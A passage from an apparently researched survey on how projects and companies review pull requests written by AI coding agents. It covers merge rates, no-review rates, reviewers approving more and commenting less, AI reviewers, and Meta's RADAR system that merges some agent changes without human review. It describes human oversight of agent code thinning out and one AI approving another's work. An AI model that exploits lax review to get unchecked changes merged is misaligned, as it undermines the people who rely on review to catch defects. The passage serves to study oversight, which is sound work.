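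Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. Projects closed 228 without any meaningful human response, 142 because another pull request already did the same job, and 99 because the change failed automated builds or tests. Reviewers called the code incorrect or incomplete in only 34 cases. Peralta's and Ehsani's teams used different categories but got roughly similar results. Among cases with a known reason, faults in the agent's work account for 53% in Peralta's sample and about 43% in Ehsani's.

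Duplicates and failed tests are also the most common reasons pull requests go unmerged in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026), which covers 8,106 bug fixes. A duplicate may not be a failure from the developer's point of view. If she has an agent attempt a task three times and merges the best attempt, the agent's merge rate is 33% even though she got what she wanted.

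Nobody gave a reason for rejecting 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests in Watanabe's data, which makes these rejections harder to interpret than those with a stated reason. Developers may have noticed a flaw and seen no point in explaining it to a machine, or they may never have looked at the pull requests.

Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 15.4% needed explicit reviewer involvement. In half of these, the agent made changes that a reviewer requested. In the other half, the reviewer added commits, often to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions. For Copilot, 59% of merged pull requests needed this involvement, compared with only one of Codex's 167. Codex users may already have had the agent correct its work before opening the pull request. The 15.4% leaves out changes that a reviewer read carefully without finding anything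 to fix, so it isn't an estimate of how many changes people reviewed.

### Larger changes and larger projects

Projects merge larger changes less often, though the difference is modest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request from Ehsani's data, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time. Failed automated checks distinguish merged from unmerged pull requests better than size does. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, which would reduce a 71% chance to 68%. The paper's coefficient for size implies that the odds fall by about 0.3% per thousand extra lines, not by 1% per line as its text states.

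Farrag cites a 2026 study by Destefanis and colleagues that found that larger pull requests were less likely to be merged, for every agent. Size may not be the cause, because large changes are more likely to be new features than documentation. But some maintainers object to size itself. One told an agent's user, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

Project size may also matter, because a change can look fine on its own but duplicate or contradict code elsewhere. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 15% to 59%), which would raise 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the increase came between small and mid-sized projects. Human pull requests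 showed a similar pattern, so this isn't clearly a weakness of agents. Either way, reviewers in bigger projects need to know more about the code outside the diff.

Farrag's study measured comments rather than merging, but it cites another 2026 paper, by Bhavnagri, which found that more popular repositories merge agents' work less often. That may be one reason Codex's merge rate was lower in AIDev's first popular subset (500-star threshold) than in the later one (100-star threshold).

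### The much lower rate at companies

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) gives a far lower merge rate, based on 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. Teams merged 32.7% of agent pull requests within 30 days of their creation or of leaving draft status, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. LinearB sells tools for managing code review, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

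The 30-day limit doesn't explain the low rate, since LinearB reports that its findings hold without a limit. The mix of agents probably explains more. LinearB's monthly chart of merge rates by tool shows Copilot and Devin, which had the lowest rates in AIDev's larger subset (43% and 54%). If those two dominate LinearB's data, its rate should be compared with something near 50% rather than with AIDev's overall 71.5%.

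The figures also depend on how each source defines an agent pull request. LinearB counts only those in which the agent takes a task, writes the code and opens the pull request itself. If a developer supervises Claude Code and then opens the pull request under her own name, it fits better in LinearB's separate "AI-assisted" category. AIDev would count the same pull request as an agent's if it still had the co-author line. LinearB's figure may therefore leave out much of the work that a person supervised from the start.

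That fits LinearB's main explanation, that many agent pull requests have no human owner who wants them merged. Companies also give agents low-priority jobs from the backlog, and reviewers hesitate over larger changes. A few heavy users may also pull the average down. In LinearB's benchmarks, about 60% of organizations merge at least 42% of agent pull requests, compared with 32.7% overall. One organization that used Devin heavily merged Devin's work almost as often as people's.

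These explanations are not quantified, so part of the gap could still reflect worse code or stricter reviewers at companies. But the rate isn't always low when a company's own staff use agents. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that its open-source .NET runtime project had merged 67.9% of pull requests from Copilot's coding agent over ten months, compared with 87.1% of those by Microsoft staff. Microsoft cautions that the agent's rate depends on which tasks people chose to give it.

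### Quality, scrutiny and the merge rate

Suppose three teams each receive 100 agent pull requests, of which 20 are defective. The first team reads them all, catches 18 of the defective ones and merges the other 82. The second merges all 100 unread. The third is too busy to look at most of them and merges 40 at random, also unread.

| Team | Merge rate | Defective share of merged changes |
|---|---|---|
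| Reads everything | 82% | 2% |
| Merges everything unread | 100% | 20% |
| Merges 40 at random, unread | 40% | 20% |

Only the first team checked anything, even though the second team's merge rate makes the agent look best and the third team's makes its reviewers look strictest. Real projects are less extreme, but they too can reject pull requests without scrutiny. In Ehsani's sample, 228 were closed without a meaningful human response. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that receiving a review was the factor most strongly correlated with merging, possibly because reviewers spend their time on changes that already look promising.

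A merge rate is a better measure of quality when the project, the kind of task and the review rules stay the same. If the first team's rate rose from 82% to 90% while its reviewers read just as carefully, the agent would probably have improved. The rate could rise by the same amount without any improvement if the reviewers had started to skim.

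## Whether people look at agent pull requests before merging them

A merge rate doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code carefully, or at all, so some researchers have studied GitHub's records of who approved or commented on each pull request, and when. One team found that people now review agents' pull requests about as often as they review each other's. Another found that as people gain experience reviewing agents' work, they approve it more readily and comment on it less.

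### A falling no-review rate

Agarwal and colleagues found the more hopeful result when they analysed GitHub data, before they built their causal theory. They sampled 3,000 repositories that had at least ten stars and had received pull requests from both agents and people between May and November 2025. They retrieved 2,860 of these and collected their pull requests up to February 2026, more than 2.5 million in total.

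In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no recorded human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which stayed near 14% throughout. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without review fell from 34% to 13%. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026 for agent pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for human ones.

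Projects that did skip review merged 69% of agents' test changes without it, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes that reorganize code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human pull requests, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects were judging which agent changes were risky. Skipping review of low-risk changes is a reasonable way to save time, though a bad test can let bad code through later.

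Part of the fall in the no-review rate may come from a change in the mix of agents. Codex dominated in mid-2025, and its users approve the work before a pull request exists, so they may have read the code without leaving a public record on GitHub. If other agents later took a larger share, the rate would drop even if nobody became more careful. The sample also excludes projects with fewer than ten stars and projects where only agents open pull requests, which probably get the least review. At companies, human review may be becoming less common. At the one described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the share of changes with any human review fell.

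### Who counts as the reviewer

The no-review rate counts a pull request as reviewed even if the only person who took part was the developer who told the agent to write it. To see how often that happened, Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who joined the discussion and averaged the results across projects. The last two rows of this table show the totals of their figures under each definition of independent review.

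| People who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| Independent review, if the invoking developer is the author | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Independent review, if she is a reviewer | 65.5% | 48.0% |

Agent pull requests get about half as much independent review as human ones when the developer who invoked the agent is counted as the author. Counting her as an independent reviewer instead would mean that agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones. It is better to count her as the author, because a developer who misunderstood the task when she wrote the instructions will probably still misunderstand it when she reads the result. One-person projects, which have no other reviewer,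 don't explain the difference, since agent pull requests still had more author-only review than human ones in a comparison within the same 1,553 projects.

The first row differs from the 12% no-review rate because it covers the whole period, including the months when most agent pull requests went unreviewed, and weights every project equally, regardless of how many pull requests it has. The overall no-review rate for human pull requests held steady at about 14%, but the equally weighted average across projects is 30.5%, so small projects must skip review much more often than large ones.

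Even the 40.1% may overstate how much the invoking developers reviewed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that people commenting on agent pull requests were often steering the agent rather than assessing its code. A developer who comments "please fix the failing test" may have read only the test report.

Independent review has increased slightly since mid-2025. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to people reviewing agent pull requests they would previously have merged without review, rather than to more people joining each review.

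### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers over seven months in 2025. They examined 11,429 reviews by the 400 people in the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They sorted the reviews into ten equal groups (deciles) by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' work at the time.

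The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first decile to 42.4% in the last, while the share that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. But the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

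The decile figures compare only the two ends of the range. The rise is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each reviewer's reviews. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

The approval rate can rise even if reviewers accept no more pull requests than before. Most reviews in the first decile (61%) were comments with no verdict, and a pull request can receive several of these before it is approved. A reviewer who comments twice on each pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%. If she later comments only once before approving, her rate rises to 50%, although she approved every pull request in both periods. She might have commented less because the agent's work needed less correction or because she demanded less correction.

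Yu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The median size of agent pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller changes. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which makes a change across all reviewers over those months less likely. In the same repositories, the approval rate for agent pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human ones fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June. That comparison doesn't follow the same people over time, so a change in who was reviewing could explain some of the divergence.

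The rise was 9.1 percentage points for people reviewing Copilot's work and 3.8 for those reviewing Devin's, and only the Copilot rise was clearly above zero. Copilot's agent was new, so its reviewers were getting used to it while GitHub was still changing it.

### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for rising approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code was usually good, and reasonably approved more of it. They may have had too many pull requests to review and resolved their doubts by approving. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews, as people do when they monitor reliable machines. The researchers favour the third explanation, combined with a growing workload, because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those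 whose rate stayed about the same didn't comment less.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who reads just as carefully will also comment less if there is less to complain about. Suppose she reviews 100 agent pull requests, 30 of them defective, and catches 80% of the defective ones. Later, either the agent gets better or she gets careless:

| | Defective | She objects to | She approves | Defective ones approved |
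|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 24 | 76 | 6 |
| Agent halves its defect rate | 15 | 12 | 88 | 3 |
| She catches 40% instead of 80% | 30 | 12 | 88 | 18 |

Her approvals and objections are identical in the last two rows, but she lets through six times as many defects in the second of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of agents' code over time, and that rising approval would be rational if that quality had improved.

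The researchers' checks don't exclude a fourth possibility. The person reviewing an agent's pull request is often the person who gave the agent the task. With practice, she may write clearer instructions and stop assigning jobs that the agent does badly, so its work deserves approval more often. That effect would grow with her experience rather than with calendar time, and it wouldn't change how she reviews colleagues' code.

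To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many defects reviewers missed. If reviewers approved more changes and a smaller share of them later needed fixing, the trust was earned. If workload was responsible, the same reviewer should miss more defects in busy weeks than in quiet ones. If habit was responsible, a reviewer should miss more defects as they complete more reviews, even in quiet weeks and when the code is no better than before. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between waiting time and approval (0.08), which gives the workload explanation little support. However, waiting time is a poor measure of how busy a reviewer is.

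Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, analysed 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They expected the comments to become vaguer and more formulaic with experience. They measured the range of vocabulary, how predictable the words were, how often a comment named a specific piece of code, and whether it asked a question or requested an action. None of the four measures got worse with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first decile and 17.5 in the last. So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were about as substantial as before.

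That is some evidence against the idea that reviewers write empty comments out of habit. It doesn't rule out habit, since a reviewer who has stopped looking may leave no comment, and an analysis of wording excludes those reviews. The researchers found that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would predict, but in a different direction for each person. A reviewer who moved to another part of the project would show the same kind of change. Approval also tended to change before the specificity of comments did, so wording would be a poor early warning of laxer approval. The researchers describe the overall rise in approval as small, at a quarter of a standard deviation.

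### Reviews in projects without agents

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) used a difference-in-differences design to test whether agents made reviewers less careful. It compared how reviews changed over time among 669 developers in 103 repositories that had adopted agents with how they changed among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. If agents did make reviewers less careful, reviews should have changed less in the second group.

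Developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after their projects adopted agents. But reviews in the comparison group changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The clearest effect of agents was that pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Testing also improved slightly.

Awan's result casts serious doubt on the claim that working with agents caused reviewers to relax, but less doubt on the claim that they relaxed at all. Awan compared developers' behaviour before and after adoption, whereas Yu and colleagues looked only at how reviews of agents' code changed as those reviews accumulated. Awan's before-and-after average could therefore hide growing carelessness with agents' pull requests in particular. Developers in the comparison group may also have reviewed AI-written code without knowing it, since a colleague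 can use an agent and leave no trace. If that made them less careful too, subtracting their change would remove part of the effect Awan was looking for.

The two comparison groups also differed, with reviews becoming more permissive in Awan's repositories without agents and approval of human pull requests falling in Yu's repositories. Awan's design is better for judging the effect of adoption because it compares each group with its own past. On this evidence, habit plausibly explains what some reviewers do, but nobody has shown that agents cause the habit.

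In a much larger study, *Augmentation with Dilution*, Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026) found instead that review depth rose by 5.3% after a project adopted agents. They used a difference-in-differences design on 11,097 repositories between January 2023 and May 2026, and conclude that agents shift work from writing code to reviewing it. Deeper review could reflect more careful reviewers or code that needs more correction. The study also runs almost a year longer than Yu's and includes the months in which Agarwal and colleagues saw projects begin to review agents' work.

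Agarwal's and Yu's findings can both be true, because the first concerns how many pull requests get a review and the second concerns what the reviewers do. If a project reviews half of its agent pull requests and its reviewers catch 80% of the defects in them, it catches 40% of all defects. If it later reviews 88% but its reviewers catch only 45%, it still catches about 40%, so the software is no safer even though the no-review rate has fallen from 50% to 12%.

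### What AI reviewers add

Some pull requests with no human review have comments from an AI reviewer. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) compared 281 agent pull requests in AIDev that only automated reviewers had commented on with 1,176 that only people had commented on. Projects merged 45.2% of the first group and 68.4% of the second. Among pull requests that were no longer open, the figures were 56% and 76%.

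This comparison doesn't show that AI review makes a change less likely to succeed, because a pull request that no person comments on may be one that nobody wanted, and an AI reviewer comments on it regardless. It also covers only pull requests whose reviews ended without a verdict, because no AI reviewer in the data had approved a pull request or formally requested changes. The 127 pull requests that projects merged after comments from automated reviewers alone may be more relevant to unchecked acceptance. Somebody decided to merge them but left no comment on the code.

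Chowdhury and Ferdous suspected that poor comments led projects to abandon changes. They searched the comments on the 98 closed, unmerged pull requests in the AI-only group for words that indicated a serious issue, such as a crash or a security hole. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words. But they didn't search the comments on the group's 127 merged pull requests, where such words may have been just as rare. Also, the most common reviewer among the 98 was GitHub's security bot, which posts the results of automated scans and isn't a general code reviewer.

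Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, did include both outcomes. They had a language model score 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 agent pull requests for relevance, clarity and conciseness. The scores barely predicted whether a project merged the change. Projects merged pull requests with more relevant comments slightly less often (a correlation of −0.09) and those with more concise comments slightly more often (0.06), and each correlation explains less than 1% of the variation. The comments may still have been useful, because a good comment can lead to a fix that gets the change merged or reveal that the change wasn't worth having.

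Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge (a correlation of 0.19), and the comments on them were less relevant on average. Large or difficult changes might attract more comments and also take longer to merge, so the comments may not have caused the delay. Developers seem to ignore most comments from AI reviewers. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of comments from people and between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI reviewers, depending on the tool.

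The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), examined how AI reviewers change what people do. It followed 207 projects through 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, from before they used AI reviewers until February 2026. In about three quarters of the projects, reviews were faster once AI agents took part. Review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in one group of projects, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in another. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers showed no clear gain.

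Dividing time by lines of code makes these figures hard to interpret. A change that takes two days works out to 20 days per thousand lines if it has 100 lines, but only 2 if it has 1,000. Except among the heavy early adopters, reviews involving agents were more likely to be of large changes, so some of their apparent speed may come from the size of the changes.

Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, which they judged by warning signs such as a missing description or a change of over 500 lines. Reviews involving AI had more of these signs than human-only reviews, mainly because of one that appears whenever the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request triggers it automatically. A comment from an AI reviewer is also enough to clear the sign for missing review, so that sign can fail to flag pull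 requests that no person reviewed. None of the signs measures how many defects got through.

When an agent started the review or several agents took part, an agent usually went through the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the fix. The record shows a human review, but the reviewer had not confirmed the bug that the change was supposed to fix.

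### Reading without comment, approval without reading

A reviewer may leave no comments because they read every line and found nothing wrong, or because they never opened the files. Farrag describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no inline comments, whether an agent or a person had written it. In Agarwal's data, 50% of agent pull requests and 38% of human ones had no review comments. The difference might mean that people read agents' work less, or that they had already read it in an editor while supervising the agent.

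*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have been more thorough, or the code may have needed more fixing.

These two kinds of error don't matter equally. Suppose a project merges 100 agent pull requests, of which 12 have no recorded review, roughly the latest rate in Agarwal's sample. If developers privately read half of those 12, six were merged unread. But if people also approved a quarter of the other 88 without reading them, and nobody else read those either, another 22 were merged unread, and the true rate of unchecked acceptance is 28%. As recorded reviews become more common, that rate depends less on how many pull requests lack a review and more on how often people approve without reading, which can't be determined from the public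 record.

To measure empty approvals, researchers would need to slip known defects into real reviews and count how many people object, in a test like Anthropic's with dangerous commands. Open-source maintainers would have good reason to resent this, but a company could do it if its engineers agreed and someone removed the defects before release.

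## Company data on review time and finished software

Unlike public repositories, company records show which task a pull request belonged to, when someone finished it, and when the company bought its AI tools. Economists and companies have used these records to study whether the extra code leads to more finished software and how review changes.

### Firms before and after they adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The paper's August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It links code activity on GitHub to staff records, calendars, tasks in the work-tracking program Jira, and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

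They used a difference-in-differences design, as Awan did. If one firm adopts agents and goes from 100 pull requests a month to 140, while a firm without them goes from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 30 pull requests a month. Because the firms adopted at different times, an early adopter can be compared with a late one.

This comparison works only if the two firms would have followed similar paths without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is reasonable, but a firm might also buy the agents sooner because it is starting an ambitious project. The project would then increase both the amount of code and the time spent reviewing it, and both increases would look like effects of AI.

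After firms adopted agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Earlier assistants, which suggested code or answered questions in a chat, raised lines added by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant. These are averages over everyone at a firm, including people who never opened the tool, so the effect on actual users is probably larger.

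To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which a team closes once the work is running in the live product. The increase after firms adopted agents was small and not significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The count would miss a gain if teams had started to put more work into each issue, so they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change, though the predictions can still miss extra work that nobody wrote down in the issue.

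Reviews also took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, so firms don't seem to have hired more people to handle the extra review.

### The November version

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November. Woodruff (2026) summarized the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, and the November figures here come from his summary. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample size.

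| | August version | November version, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Workers | About 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | 13.7% more (borderline significance) |

The new estimate for finished issues is just above the 12% that the August version ruled out. The agents may have improved during the five extra months, or firms may have learned to use them better. The sample also lost at least 63 firms, which alone could have changed the result. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

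The time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once started. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew a claim he had made two days earlier, that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it. He now thinks the typical firm "responds by reading harder".

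The labour figures make it less certain that reviewers are reading more closely. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If these figures are comparable with the 35.7% rise in pull requests, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 divided by 1.357). Lines per pull request also rose by about 6%, so reviewers seem to have spent about as much effort on each line as before. The 58.5% rise in review time is probably a rise in elapsed time, which would include the hours when a change is back with its author, so it can grow a lot without anyone reading more closely. Even so, review effort seems to have kept up with 44% more code, which is better than many people feared.

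Woodruff also argues that the gap between the 35.7% increase in pull requests and the 13.7% increase in finished issues is work that reviewers caught and sent back. That may be true of some of it, but developers could also be merging several pull requests for an issue that used to need one, or using agents for small improvements that never had an issue.

The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which is some evidence that large numbers of defects weren't getting through. Woodruff points out that counting bug reports in Jira is very different from counting outages, and that the paper has no data on incidents. He also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

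### Why worse drafts slow a team down

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both how much code developers produce and how good it is when it reaches a reviewer.

Suppose a team's reviewers can do 100 rounds of review a week. Before the team uses coding agents, 80 pull requests arrive each week and a quarter need a second round, which takes all 100 rounds. Agents then raise the number of pull requests to 100. If quality stays the same, these need 125 rounds, so the team still finishes only 80 a week and a backlog builds up. If half of the 100 need a second round, each takes 1.5 rounds on average, and the team finishes only 67. If the team then moves enough people from coding to review to do 143 rounds a week, it finishes 95, which is 19% more than before it used agents.

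The observed pattern fits this account. Pull requests grew only slightly, so their size can't explain much of the increase in comments and revisions. But reviewers may also have become stricter. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company that began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule lengthens reviews even if the drafts haven't gotten worse, though one interview doesn't show how common these rules are.

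Adding reviewers may not help quickly. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI reviewers, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Chen and Stratton also used the model to project the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The first projection resembles the ceiling in the weak-link model. Woodruff worries that numbers like these will pressure managers to make review look faster, for instance by letting one AI model approve another's work, which a chart of approval times wouldn't distinguish from a real speedup.

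### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool. By the time agents spread, many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, so the researchers matched each new user with a developer from the same week one year earlier who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks.

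Matching can't control for everything else that changed on GitHub between the two years. The researchers checked that users and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. They also ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI, to see whether the method would produce an effect where there shouldn't be one.

The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, supervised agents and unsupervised agents.

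| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. Their elasticity of 0.25 is the value that makes their model fit the decline in the table, so it isn't separate evidence about the cause.

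The decline begins well before a colleague gets involved. Lines per pull request rose about sevenfold, and most of that increase arises while the developer and her agent are working alone. Reading the code herself may be slowing her down, or many of the lines may be worth little, as in the longest solution in Borg's experiment.

Later in the process, the measure may hide some of the gain because it records whether a developer released software, not how much each release contained. A project that publishes an update every month would show no increase even if each update had three times as many features. There may also be a delay, since code can ship weeks or months after someone writes it. Quartz (2026) notes that the study can't fully separate a delay from a permanent gap, and that its data on unsupervised agents cover only early adoption.

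"Human work" also doesn't have to mean review. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks people have to finish because AI does them badly. A lone developer with a public project may have no reviewer, and could release less than she writes because she hasn't decided what to build next. Chen and Stratton measured review, so their data are better evidence about it.

A shortage of users could also hold back software, and faster review would not fix that. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on the App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps never attract even a modest number of users.

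### Larger changes at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change merged by a person at the company grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines of code. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and the researchers attribute over 80% of that rise to agents. Together, the two figures imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the researchers don't say by how much. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

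Estimates of how much changes have grown vary widely:

- Chen and Stratton's November figures imply about 6% more lines per pull request after a firm adopts agents.
- At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the median pull request went from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026.
- Demirer's figures imply roughly seven times as many lines per pull request.

The figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of a firm's adoption on all its developers, whether or not they use agents. Meta's figure is the change over a year in which many other things happened. Demirer's is a ratio of two averages, and a few people generating enormous amounts of code could raise that ratio. A change of 61 lines, the median, is still small enough for a colleague to read in one sitting.

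Meta responded with RADAR, the system that merges some changes without human review. An agent's change must first come from an approved source and avoid sensitive areas, such as code that the company's financial reporting depends on. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a threshold continue. Next, a language model reads the code and sorts each part into safe categories, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as a possible security hole. If it finds any risk, or its confidence is below 8 out of 10, the change goes to a person. RADAR merges the remaining changes after a delay, during which someone can still object.

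Changes written by people go through a similar process with a stricter default threshold. Some can be merged immediately and reviewed afterwards, and the safest need no human review.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so these lower rates don't prove that automated review is safer. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at about 13 times the rate of the rest, even if every change got the same review. RADAR's other filters would widen the gap.

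The low incident rate shows that Meta can identify changes for which skipping human review does little harm. That condition made selective review worthwhile in the earlier cost example. Meta's experts also examined the incidents and concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of them, though this is hard to judge afterwards.

The time savings are harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long. Time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Again, RADAR handles simpler changes, which people would presumably also have approved faster than average.

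### Atlassian's AI reviewer

Atlassian, which makes Jira, requires a colleague to review every change and uses AI to help with that review rather than replace it. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the company's own tool. One language model reads each new pull request and drafts comments, a second discards comments that don't match the code, and a third filters out vague ones. Over a year, the tool posted more than 54,000 comments.

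Between January and July 2025, pull requests with comments from the tool had a median cycle time of 14.35 hours, 31% less than the 20.73 hours for those without. They also averaged 2.87 comments from people, compared with 4.45.

These pull requests came from the same set of repositories, but the tool's comments weren't assigned at random. The tool posts nothing if no comment passes its filters, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of code. The researchers therefore also looked at weekly figures for all pull requests in those repositories, from a year before the tool's wide release to 24 weeks after it. Cycle time and human comments both fell after the release. This is better evidence, but there were no repositories without the tool for comparison, so other changes at Atlassian around then could have contributed.

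Tantithamthavorn and colleagues take the drop in human comments as a sign that the tool reduced reviewers' workload. That would be good news if the tool's comments covered the points people used to make. But in a separate test on past changes, only 4% of its comments made a similar point to a human reviewer's in about the same place. The test was demanding, and the tool's other comments were often useful. Developers changed the code in response to 38.7% of the tool's comments, compared with 44.5% of those from people. Still, if the tool and reviewers comment on different things, some of what people used to point out may now go unmentioned. Reviewers would also leave fewer comments and finish sooner if they trusted the tool and looked less closely.

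In a promotional post, Atlassian claims a larger effect, a 45% cut in cycle time that saved more than a day. Cycle time before the cut would have been over 53 hours, far above the medians in the study, so Atlassian must be measuring different pull requests or using a different kind of average.

### Slower reviews and more merges without review

Companies that sell engineering analytics also publish figures. In 2025, Faros reported on more than 10,000 developers and found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times. LinearB reports that agents' pull requests wait longer for a reviewer than manual ones do. Both companies sell products to managers worried about review delays, and teams that adopt a lot of AI differ from other teams in many ways. Chen and Stratton's data also come from such a vendor, Jellyfish, but it isn't responsible for the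 analysis and checked the manuscript only for proprietary information.

The vendors and the economists broadly agree about waiting times but seem to disagree about scrutiny. Faros has reported an increase in merges without any review, while Chen and Stratton find that reviews are slower and more demanding.

Both can happen at the same company. In June 2025, the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, it had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table scales the paper's figures to a baseline of 100 pull requests.

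| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who left comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

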